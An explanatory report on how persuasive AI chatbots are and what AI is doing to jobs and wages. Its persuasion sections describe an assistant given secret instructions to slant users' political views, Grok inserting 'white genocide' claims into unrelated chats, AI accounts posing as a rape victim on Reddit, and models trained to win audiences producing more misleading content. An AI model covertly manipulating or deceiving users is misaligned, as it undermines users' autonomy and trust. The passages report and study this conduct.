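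People were also more cautious about what they would repeat. In the experiment with newer models, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. Arguments against a conspiracy reduced the share who would post in favour of it by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it increased that share by no more than 9 points with any model, which is too small to distinguish clearly from chance. If people behave this way on real platforms, private conversations could spread false beliefs that a study of public posts would mostly miss.

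### How measurements go wrong

Using AI models in place of human participants is cheap, but it can greatly exaggerate how persuasive a model is. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 persuaded 93.7% of simulated voters and 63.1% of human ones. Models that persuaded more simulated voters also tended to persuade more human ones, so simulations may help to rank models before a trial with people, even when the size of the effect is wrong.

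*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) found that simulated people changed their opinions as humans do only when the models received realistic starting views, and some models failed even then. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) checks simulations against Change My View, an online forum where people mark the replies that changed their minds. An assessor who receives a persuasion score based on simulated voters should ask for a similar comparison with real people.

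Without a comparison group, researchers may credit a chatbot with a change in opinion that came from the week's news. Costello and colleagues left out a neutral conversation because earlier experiments of the same kind had found almost no change among people who discussed something unrelated. A company that reports only how its own users' opinions changed usually has no such evidence.

Testing only one topic can also mislead. Across the ten policy issues in the study of expert persuaders, AI's lead over people ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points, so two teams that each ran a careful experiment on one of those issues could publish results that differed threefold. Choosing several issues at random from a long list is safer than testing only the one in the headlines.

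The hardest problem to fix is that participants are paid for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that 14-minute conversations are difficult to reproduce outside a paid survey. Most people can close a campaign's chat window whenever they like. If one in 20 of the people a campaign contacts stayed for the whole conversation, and the rest left before it had any effect, a 13-point effect would average 0.65 points across everyone contacted.

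## Estimating persuasion outside the laboratory

In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller described persuasion as two steps: a person first receives a message, and then accepts or rejects it. Paid experiments measure only acceptance. An estimate for the real world has to include both steps:

effect per person contacted = share who receive the message × effect on those who receive it

Suppose a chatbot changes the minds of 10% of the people who talk with it, but only 1% of the voters a campaign contacts start a conversation. The chatbot then wins over one in 1,000 of the voters contacted. If 90% of voters see an advertisement and it changes the mind of one viewer in 500, it wins over almost twice as many.

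### What a persuaded voter costs

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* estimates the cost of both steps, using two experiments with 10,417 people. The first was the comparison of a chatbot with a teacher's video. The second compared a newer model with real campaign ads of 30–60 seconds, and added two issues, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Across the three issues, the chatbot and the ads changed the share of people in favour by almost the same amount. The researchers assumed a lasting effect of 5 percentage points for either method, based on the effect that remained about a month after the first experiment.

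For the ads, they took the price of YouTube videos that viewers can't skip. Campaign practitioners put this at $50 per 1,000 views, or $0.05 per view. People pay less attention to an ad at home than in a paid survey, so the researchers asked 12 academics and practitioners how much of the laboratory effect would survive. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest, which reduced the effect from 5 percentage points to 0.05, or 0.0005 votes per view:

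$0.05 per view ÷ 0.0005 votes per view = $100 per vote

To find out what it costs to get someone to talk with a chatbot, they bought ads on Meta's platforms. They spent $199.74 and reached 14,523 accounts. Of these, 650 clicked and 55 typed at least one message to the chatbot. With five cents for running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. The researchers assumed that it would have its full laboratory effect:

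$3.68 per conversation ÷ 0.05 votes per conversation = $74 per vote

A second ad offered people $1 to chat, which lowered the cost to $53 per vote. Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies, was cheaper still at $48, but it had only about 110,000 active users in the United States. Reaching all of them would win 5,500 votes.

The second ad was also used to estimate how far the method could grow. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, a campaign that showed the ad to 130 million American adults would get about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. The unpaid ad behind the $74 figure drew fewer people, and at its rate the total would be about 25,000 votes. "Votes" is a loose term in both cases, because the experiments measured support for policies such as cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants, not how people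 voted.

### Changing the assumptions

The calculation cuts the ad's effect to 1% of its laboratory size and leaves the chatbot's effect whole, even though both effects come from paid participants. The researchers acknowledge that this may overstate what chatbots can do. The result changes completely under other assumptions:

| Share of the laboratory effect that survives | Cost per vote, ads | Cost per vote, chatbot |
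|---|---|---|
| Ads 1%, chatbot 100% (the researchers' choice) | $100 | $74 |
| Both 1% | $100 | $7,360 |
| Both 14% (the experts' median for ads) | $7 | $526 |
| Both 60% | $2 | $123 |
| Ads 14%, chatbot 100% | $7 | $74 |

A chatbot conversation costs about 74 times as much as an ad view. If both methods keep the same share of their laboratory effect, the chatbot also costs about 74 times as much per vote, whatever that share is. The chatbot can cost less per vote only if ads keep less than about 1.4% of their laboratory effect, and the experts' median estimate of that share was ten times as high.

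The price of ads can also reverse the ranking. According to Google, 1,000 views cost $2.70 to $8.10, whereas the $50 figure is based on what practitioners paid in the 2024 election. At Google's prices, ads would cost $5 to $16 per vote even if only 1% of their effect remained.

Applying the same discount to chatbots and ads may not be right either. The experts answered a question about YouTube ads, and someone who chooses to talk with a chatbot may pay more attention than someone waiting for a video to start. But Meta users seemed less willing to engage than the participants in the experiments. In 59% of the conversations that the $1 offer produced, the user typed nothing. If chatbots kept half of their effect and ads kept 14%, a vote would cost $147 with chatbots and $7 with ads.

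The reversal shows that a cost-per-vote estimate can be worth little when it depends on a number nobody has measured. An assessor should first apply the same discount to both methods, then vary each discount separately and report the value at which the ranking changes. Here, the 1.4% threshold is more useful than either cost estimate because a reader who knows something about advertising can judge whether it is plausible.

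Models have also become more persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven newer models in experiments with 19,145 people. On immigration, the models raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a human advocate's video. On the minimum wage, the models' effect was 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an ad. The minimum wage comparison is weaker because participants saw a blank page instead of the ad after a technical fault, so the researchers adapted a figure from their earlier experiment.

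These models were therefore about 1.5 to 2.3 times as persuasive as ads. If both effects are discounted equally, a vote won by a chatbot would still cost 32 to 49 times as much as one won by an ad. A cheaper way to reach people could make up the rest of the difference, but better arguments can't.

### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

A company that runs a popular assistant doesn't need to pay to reach an audience. In May 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. Those claims were easy to notice, but a company could also instruct its assistant to favour one side more subtly.

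Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested such an instruction in a field experiment. They built an assistant with web search and voice that ran on two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota by email. Participants could import their preferences from the assistant they already used, and spent four weeks using the new one to plan trips, check facts and do other ordinary tasks.

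The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For 1,422 of them, the assistant had secret instructions to argue against the person's existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It was to add a sentence or two when a conversation touched on subjects such as jobs, taxes or poverty, but at most once per conversation and only if there was a natural opening. Another 1,106 people used the assistant without these instructions. The remaining 632 did too, but at the end of the eight weeks they also had one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

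The eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (0.05 points on a five-point scale), an effect barely distinguishable from zero. One open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations (0.49 points). The researchers treated one question, about a payment of $1,500 a month, as a hypothetical referendum. The covert campaign shifted the vote by 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7, and the open conversation shifted it by 21. Weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the covert effect grew over time.

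Part of the explanation is that the assistant seldom raised basic income with the people it was trying to persuade. It did so in only about 3.4% of their conversations, and after five weeks it had raised the topic with just a third of them. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which increased the share of people to 60% by the end. They had chosen basic income because it fits many everyday subjects. Immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

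Even among people who received at least one argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in an open one. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but their views did not shift any more.

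Timing exaggerates the contrast somewhat. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas many people in the covert group had last heard an argument days or weeks earlier. Among those in the covert group who had an opening for an argument within 24 hours of the final survey, the effect was 0.099, but people's own behaviour determined who was in this subgroup, so the comparison is not a clean experiment. If the open conversation's effect faded as GPT-4o's did in the 2025 British experiments, it would fall to about 0.14 standard deviations after a month, which is four times the covert effect instead of ten times. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later that could have settled this, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

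A side experiment suggests that secrecy was not the main obstacle. During the first month, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had a hidden instruction either to present social media favourably or to give both sides. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore work reasonably well if people discuss the subject.

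### A small shift among many users

Velez and colleagues conclude that it may be difficult to persuade users both effectively and without detection by changing an assistant's instructions. They add that a company would have to argue more openly to have a larger effect, which would make the persuasion easier to detect and could drive users away. The experiment supports the first conclusion well but provides less evidence about the danger to an election, which depends on the number of users as well as the effect on each.

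An assistant might have 10 million users who intend to vote in a referendum, half of them on the side its owner opposes. A covert instruction that changed the votes of 1% of those 5 million people would switch 50,000 votes. Because each switch takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, this could overturn a lead of almost 100,000. The owner would also avoid the cost of recruiting listeners, which made campaign chatbots so expensive.

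Scaling up the experiment's interval gives a range from 80,000 votes in the unintended direction to 185,000 in the intended one. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects in a prominent election, where people hold firmer views than they do about basic income. Participants also had to hold ten conversations a week to be paid, which may have made the effect larger than it would be outside the experiment. Other features may have reduced it: the instruction was deliberately restrained, nobody had trained the models to be more persuasive, and participants knew that they might encounter persuasive content. Velez and colleagues grant that an effect of this size could matter in a close election.

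Whether users would punish a company is also less certain than the paper suggests. Compared with the comparison group, people in the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and were less inclined to recommend it or keep using it, by similar amounts. But they trusted it as much, and the number of messages they sent did not detectably differ. Because participants were paid to keep talking, the study couldn't show how many would have left. Outside auditors may be a stronger deterrent than annoyed users, since they can ask an assistant the same questions every week and notice when its answers change.

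The largest opportunity for persuasion comes when users bring up politics themselves, as they did with social media in the side experiment. This seems to be rare. An Anthropic analysis cited by Velez and colleagues found that about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 featured elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation. At that rate, 100 million conversations in a week would still include about 10,000 requests for advice on how to vote, from people who would probably give the answer some weight.

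### The search for effects in real campaigns

Hackenburg and colleagues found AI more persuasive than debate champions in laboratory studies, but clear cases of AI persuasion changing an election are hard to find. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting someone's attention is much harder than persuading them. This extends the argument he, Altay and Mercier made about misinformation in 2023.

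Campaigns have tested whether people will give chatbots that attention. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how candidates in the 2026 midterms used AI to exchange text messages with voters. Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. One of these candidates, Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, calls himself "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel someone was listening.

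*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives figures for just one campaign. Only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If a campaign texted a million people and got the same response rates, 17,000 would reply. A lasting effect of 5 percentage points on everyone who replied would win 850 votes. If only those who stayed for an hour or more were affected, it would win 85 to 170.

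Tadepalli also looks for an effect in the midterm results. Republican-affiliated groups paid for most of the AI-made campaign ads, but polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. If the ads had changed many minds late in the campaign, he argues, Republicans should have beaten their polls. This is weak evidence against a small effect. The identified AI ads accounted for less than 2% of campaign spending, and many other things can cause a four-point polling error. A voter persuaded by an ad in September would also have told pollsters her new opinion in October. The results do make it unlikely that AI ads had an enormous effect, but they don't test persuasion through conversation, because the ads were videos.

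His other evidence comes from foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These operations failed, but OpenAI could report only on those it had found, and a more skilful one might have escaped notice.

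In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) places current AI's persuasive ability somewhere between that of the typical person and the typical professional persuader. This is lower than the experiments suggest, because he gives more weight to AI's apparently modest influence in the world. He defines persuasion broadly, to include winning attention, building relationships and spreading ideologies. An AI that beats a champion debater in a chat window could still be mediocre at these, so his estimate and the laboratory results can both be right.

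He also suggests that experiments might understate what AI can do because ethical researchers don't let it lie freely. In a covert study on Reddit's Change My View forum, researchers from Zurich used AI accounts that posed, for example, as a rape victim and as a trauma counsellor. The accounts changed minds at a rate around the 98th percentile of users. OpenAI's own test had put GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile, but in that test contractors only rated how good the arguments were. The Reddit study is rare evidence of AI persuading people who had not signed up for an experiment. However, people come to that forum to have their views challenged, so the AI had little more need to win their attention than it would in a paid survey.

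The disagreement is largely about whether AI has had little influence because it persuades badly outside the laboratory or because it has had few opportunities to persuade people. A larger audience won't help much if AI persuades badly, but if it only lacks opportunities, its influence could grow quickly once someone provides them. The text-message figures point to a lack of opportunity. The covert experiment is also partly evidence of weak persuasion, since even people who received the message changed their views little, but a passing remark about basic income is a poor test of what a full conversation could do. The evidence so far favours Simon's view of present campaigns but gives little reason to expect AI's influence to stay limited.

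### Ways to reach more people

Advertising inside chats could remove most of the cost of finding listeners. In the calculation above, recruiting someone to talk accounted for $3.63 of the $3.68, and running the model for five cents. The researchers also assumed five cents for one view of a YouTube ad, so a provider that already has a user's attention could hold a persuasive conversation for about the cost of showing one video. Assuming equal discounts for both and the newer models' advantage over ads, each dollar spent on these conversations would win 1.5 to 2.3 times as many votes as one spent on YouTube.

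Kahn (2025), in *The problem with ‘human in the loop’ AI?*, noted that Google planned to bring ads to its Gemini chatbot. The influence of such ads will depend on their form. A labelled box beneath an answer is easy to ignore and has little in common with the conversations in the experiments. An assistant that argues for a sponsor's position over several exchanges would be much closer to those conversations, and the five-cent comparison applies only to that case.

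Campaigns can also try to influence how chatbots answer questions that voters already ask. In Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026), Jordan Haines of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to stand for office, says candidates have "an immense amount of control" over what chatbots say about them. This is a practitioner's opinion and not a measurement. If Haines is right, a campaign could reach voters when they want information, without paying a provider or persuading anyone to open a chat window. The covert experiment changed only an assistant's instructions, so it doesn't show how well biased sources would work.

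Long relationships with assistants may make people more receptive. The 2025 cost study predicts that chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users come to trust them, but the evidence so far is weak. During the first month with Velez and colleagues' assistant, average trust rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. The later covert effect was 0.060 standard deviations among people who trusted the assistant and 0.021 among those who did not, but chance could easily explain the difference. Three months with a new assistant is also short compared with the years some people may spend with one that remembers their health problems and family arguments.

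Competition could make AI-generated content more persuasive and less honest without anyone intending it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience of twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories, and the simulated people chose between pairs of messages. In one version of the training, the models learned from the messages that most of the audience preferred. In the other, they also learned to predict the audience's comments.

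Training helped the models win, but usually made their messages worse in other ways. These results are for the version that included the comments:

| Task and model | Share of contests won against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading content, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
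| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

The paper's abstract reports 188.6% more disinformation for Qwen on social media, which is correct but sounds more dramatic than a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs gains with harms from a different model or training method. In the last row of the table, the model won more contests while producing less disinformation, so success does not always require dishonesty. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

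Simulated audiences can differ greatly from real ones, so El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions. The participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. That check covered only sales. Nobody tested whether real voters would reward the misleading campaign statements, or whether customers who discovered that a product feature was made up would buy from the same company again.

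Competition also rewards different behavior depending on who is competing. The models in *Moloch's Bargain* competed for a sale, a vote or a click, as an advertiser does. A company that runs an assistant competes to keep people using it. Velez and colleagues used a model that predicts which answers people prefer to compare covert replies with openly persuasive replies to the same messages. The model rated the covert reply higher in 67% of pairs, and in 80% of the pairs where the open reply brought up basic income. Competition for users may therefore discourage political lectures, but it gives a company much less reason to avoid a brief slant that most users would hardly notice.

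## Assessing the effects on jobs and wages

Generative AI can harm workers through a series of steps. AI becomes able to do part of a job, employers adopt it, they change how many people they hire and for how many hours, and pay adjusts. If the losses are large or fast enough, they also affect families, towns and public budgets. An assessor should measure each step separately, because a large change at one step can produce almost none at the next. In Denmark, most employers in 11 highly exposed occupations had introduced chatbots or encouraged their use by late 2024, yet *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found no effect on average earnings or hours.

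### Tasks and jobs

Economists usually start by treating a job as a set of tasks. Task exposure is the share of those tasks that AI could do or speed up. Many studies measure it with ratings published in 2024 by Eloundou and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to assess the tasks listed in a US government database of occupations.

In Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's task model, automation has opposing effects on employment. Displacement reduces the labour needed for a given amount of output. Higher productivity lowers costs, which can increase sales and therefore the need for workers in the remaining tasks. Automation also creates new tasks, such as checking what the machine produced.

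Suppose an insurer employs 100 claims handlers, who spend 40% of their time reading files. AI halves the reading time, so 80 people can now handle the same number of claims. If lower premiums bring in 10% more business, the insurer needs 88 people, plus perhaps four to check the AI's summaries, for a total of 92. If they bring in 25% more business, it needs 104, including the four checkers. Task exposure is 40% in both cases, so to predict whether employment will rise or fall, an assessor also needs to know how customers respond to lower prices.

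The best-known forecast made without this step was about radiology. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that more than 500 AI imaging products now have US regulatory clearance, yet radiologists are so scarce that some hospitals and imaging centres have backlogs of over a month. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with patients' histories, decide which cases are urgent and sign the reports. An ageing population has also raised demand for scans, so we can't infer from the shortage how many radiologists hospitals would employ without AI.

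Humlum and Vestergaard found direct evidence of new tasks among chatbot users in Denmark. About 8% of users whose employers had done nothing to promote the tools had taken on tasks that didn't exist before, such as reviewing AI output or writing rules for its use. The share was about 17% in workplaces that promoted chatbots. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other work.

### Acemoglu's productivity calculation

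Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, estimated how much AI would add over ten years to total factor productivity, meaning the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. The method uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which for small changes reduces the problem to one multiplication:

share of tasks affected × average cost saving = productivity gain

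4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

Acemoglu calculated both inputs by multiplying two numbers. He treated 19.9% of tasks, weighted by their economic importance, as exposed to AI, and assumed that employers would find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which gives 4.6%. Experiments with customer-support agents and professional writers had found average labour savings of 27%, and labour made up 53.5% of costs, so the total cost saving was 14.4%. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to 0.53% because the experiments covered tasks that are fairly easy for AI to learn.

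The same inputs give a rough estimate of displacement. If AI saves 27% of the labour in 4.6% of tasks, it frees about 1.2% of all labour over the decade. In a workforce of 160 million, that equals about 2 million jobs, not counting any work added by higher sales or new tasks.

Three of the inputs now look out of date. The 23% came from a study of computer vision, where an employer often had to pay for a system built for one purpose. A chatbot subscription costs little and covers many tasks. The 27% came from models several generations old. The 19.9% reflects ratings made when chatbots answered questions but could rarely carry out a project.

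The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent managed 2.5%. Thirteen months later, Anthropic (2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This is a large gain, but it doesn't mean that AI could replace 41.3% of freelancers. The projects come with a brief, whereas much of a freelancer's work is finding out what the client wants. A client who doesn't know which results are good also has to check them all.

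Adoption has moved quickly too. In Denmark, the share of surveyed firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, according to Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firm Size*. In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, cite a survey in which 46% of adults used language models at work by mid-2025. Putting the Danish figure into the formula gives these results:

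| Scenario | Exposed tasks | Share of those done with AI | Labour saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| 43% adoption, AI used for every exposed task | 19.9% | 43% | 27% | 1.2% |
| 43% adoption, AI used for half of them | 19.9% | 21.5% | 27% | 0.62% |
| More capable AI (all three inputs assumed) | 40% | 50% | 40% | 4.3% |

The second row is too high for 2025, because a firm counts as an adopter even if only one department uses AI to draft emails. The third row is more plausible. It gives roughly the gain Acemoglu expected after ten years, but only three years after ChatGPT's release. The last row illustrates how sensitive the answer is. The formula becomes less reliable as the changes get larger, and it leaves out new products and faster scientific research.

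We can't yet tell from official statistics which of these scenarios is right. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* that output per hour rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter. Acemoglu's estimate amounts to less than 0.07% a year and the last row to about 0.4%. Either could be masked by other influences on output per hour, such as investment in equipment and the business cycle. The 2.1% rise was at the low end of the range over the past two years, so there was no visible surge.

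### Young workers in US payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the most closely watched employment study, uses records from the payroll company ADP. The August 2026 version follows 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI and divides them into five groups.

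After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the group of jobs most exposed to AI grew by about 4%. Among people aged 22–25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If their employment in the exposed jobs had grown as fast as in the others, 100 jobs would have become 110 instead of 89, so employment was 19% below that level. Almost half of this gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, though newspaper readers could easily mistake it for a 19% fall. The gap was 15% in data to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

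Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Hiring has slowed across the economy, and the many AI-written applications may slow it further, but it slowed more for young people in occupations exposed to AI. The declines in employment were also concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it mainly to help with their work.

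Rising interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation. The Federal Reserve was raising rates when ChatGPT came out, and software firms, for instance, hire more when borrowing is cheap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore adjusted for how strongly each occupation responds to interest rates, and for other differences between occupations. These estimates compare the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, at firms present in the data since 2018:

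| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | ±7 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 | ±8 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | ±9 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 | ±11 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap by this measure, and the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. Education is a more serious problem, because adjusting for it halves the gap and leaves an estimate that could be due to chance. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI, in which case the adjustment is right. But if AI is especially good at what universities teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect we want to measure. We can't tell which is true from the payroll data alone.

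Some of the differences between occupations also began before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, add that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and that this discrepancy is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a relative shortfall of about 12 or 13% in a national survey, although the number of young people in exposed jobs had barely changed. There is therefore fairly good evidence that young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind, but how much of the gap AI caused is unknown.

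### Danish firms that adopted AI

Comparing occupations can't show whether the employers that cut hiring were using AI. Denmark has data on both hiring and AI use. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces there in late 2024 and linked their answers to official records. They compared chatbot users with similar non-users, before and after chatbots arrived, and ruled out average effects on earnings or hours larger than 2% in either direction.

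They also found that early-career employment fell in exposed occupations, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut young workers' employment any more than other workplaces had. This is the best evidence against the simple explanation that firms adopt AI and stop hiring junior workers.

Comparing employers that use AI with those that don't can understate AI's total effect on jobs. An agency that uses AI might take customers from one that doesn't, and the jobs would then disappear at the agency without AI. Employers who expect to adopt AI next year may also stop hiring now, while they still count as non-adopters.

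The records in that study ended in December 2024. Bonin and colleagues, writing for Denmark's central bank, followed firms that first used AI in 2023 until late 2025. They estimated each firm's employment trend before 2023 and measured how far employment later departed from it. Compared with non-adopters, adopters' employment was about 6% below trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. It was 25% below trend in highly exposed occupations and 7% below in others. The adopters hired less but did not lay off more people.

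The longer period explains only part of the disagreement, since the central bank's economists found a gap of 6% at about the time the earlier study ended. Firm size may explain more, because the whole decline occurred at adopters with fewer than 100 full-time-equivalent employees, which fell about 15% below trend, while larger adopters stayed on trend. The two studies also define adoption differently, as one surveyed workers in 11 occupations about whether their employer encouraged chatbots, and the other used an official survey of whether firms used AI.

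Neither comparison is an experiment, because firms choose whether to adopt AI. A small firm that expects a bad year might buy AI to save money and hire fewer people for the same reason. Bonin and colleagues do not claim a causal effect, and they attribute only about a quarter of the weaker employment in exposed industries to adoption. The adopting firms that shrank employed too few people to affect total national employment.

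The share of junior staff can fall even when the number of junior jobs does not. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, studied 1.25 billion job postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. When multinational companies adopted AI, the junior share at their foreign affiliates fell, mainly because senior employment grew. For example, if a firm with 20 juniors and 80 seniors adds ten seniors, it still has 20 juniors, but their share falls from 20% to about 18%.

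### Why national figures barely move

Yale University's Budget Lab, a policy research centre, tracks the entire US labour market. Researchers there and at the Brookings Institution looked at the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI, and at whether unemployed people increasingly came from exposed jobs (NewsNation, *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?*). Their first report found that most changes in the mix of occupations were already under way in 2021 (Fortune, *The AI jobs apocalypse is not yet upon us*, 2025). The update of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*, 2026).

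This is compatible with the payroll study. People aged 22–25 made up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations. A 19% shortfall among those workers is at most 1.1% of total employment (10% × 57% × 19%). A national index can easily miss a change of that size over three and a half years. Unemployment records also can't be used to classify graduates who have never had a job as exposed, because that classification depends on a person's former job.

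Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used survey data through August 2026 to study unemployment among new graduates. They found no unusual rise that summer, and no significant increase relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one raised the unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points but didn't change these findings.

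An assessor who looks only at the unemployment rate can miss some of the harm, because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a café counts as employed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares graduates by field of study. For those whose degrees were most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

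The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) gives a good reason not to blame AI for all of young people's difficulties in the job market. Unemployment also rose over three years among those without degrees, who are much less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI. A general slowdown could explain the rise in both groups, and AI could explain an additional loss among certain graduates.

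Comparing employment with an old trend is less informative. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports an estimate that the US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. But that decline began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few firms could have reorganised around it. The researchers who made the estimate also point to higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

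Another review, Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, calls the evidence inconclusive and says it is premature to claim that particular groups have been harmed. That is too cautious about whether young workers in exposed jobs have fallen behind, but reasonable about whether AI is the cause.

### Pay and labour's share of income

Pay within the same job has changed little. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers changed how many people they employed rather than base pay, which excludes bonuses and shares. The Danish central bank's economists found no effect on wages. The Census result can still be right, because average earnings fall when people move from well-paid sectors to badly paid ones, even if no employer cuts anyone's pay.

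Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. According to *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026), 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share is below half.

Labour's share can fall even when pay rises. If output per hour rises by 2.1% and hourly pay by 1% after inflation, the share drops from 50% to about 49.5%. The measure also leaves out most income of the self-employed and includes wear and tear on equipment in the total. More importantly, labour's share was already falling well before generative AI, so only a departure from that trend could count as AI's effect. The record low is a reason to watch how the gains from AI are divided, but it is weak evidence that AI has reduced workers' share.

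### The case for adjustment

Many economists expect workers to adjust, and a long record of failed alarms supports them. Chicago Booth Review reports that Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she feared it would make her subjects beggars. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu argue in their 2026 book *Messy Jobs* that most jobs are bundles of tasks that have to be done together, so AI can automate one task without automating the job.

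The Danish records support part of this argument. Chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation, and Humlum and Vestergaard found that earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who switched than for other employed workers. People who were already doing well may have been more likely both to use chatbots and to find better jobs, so chatbots may not have caused the whole difference.

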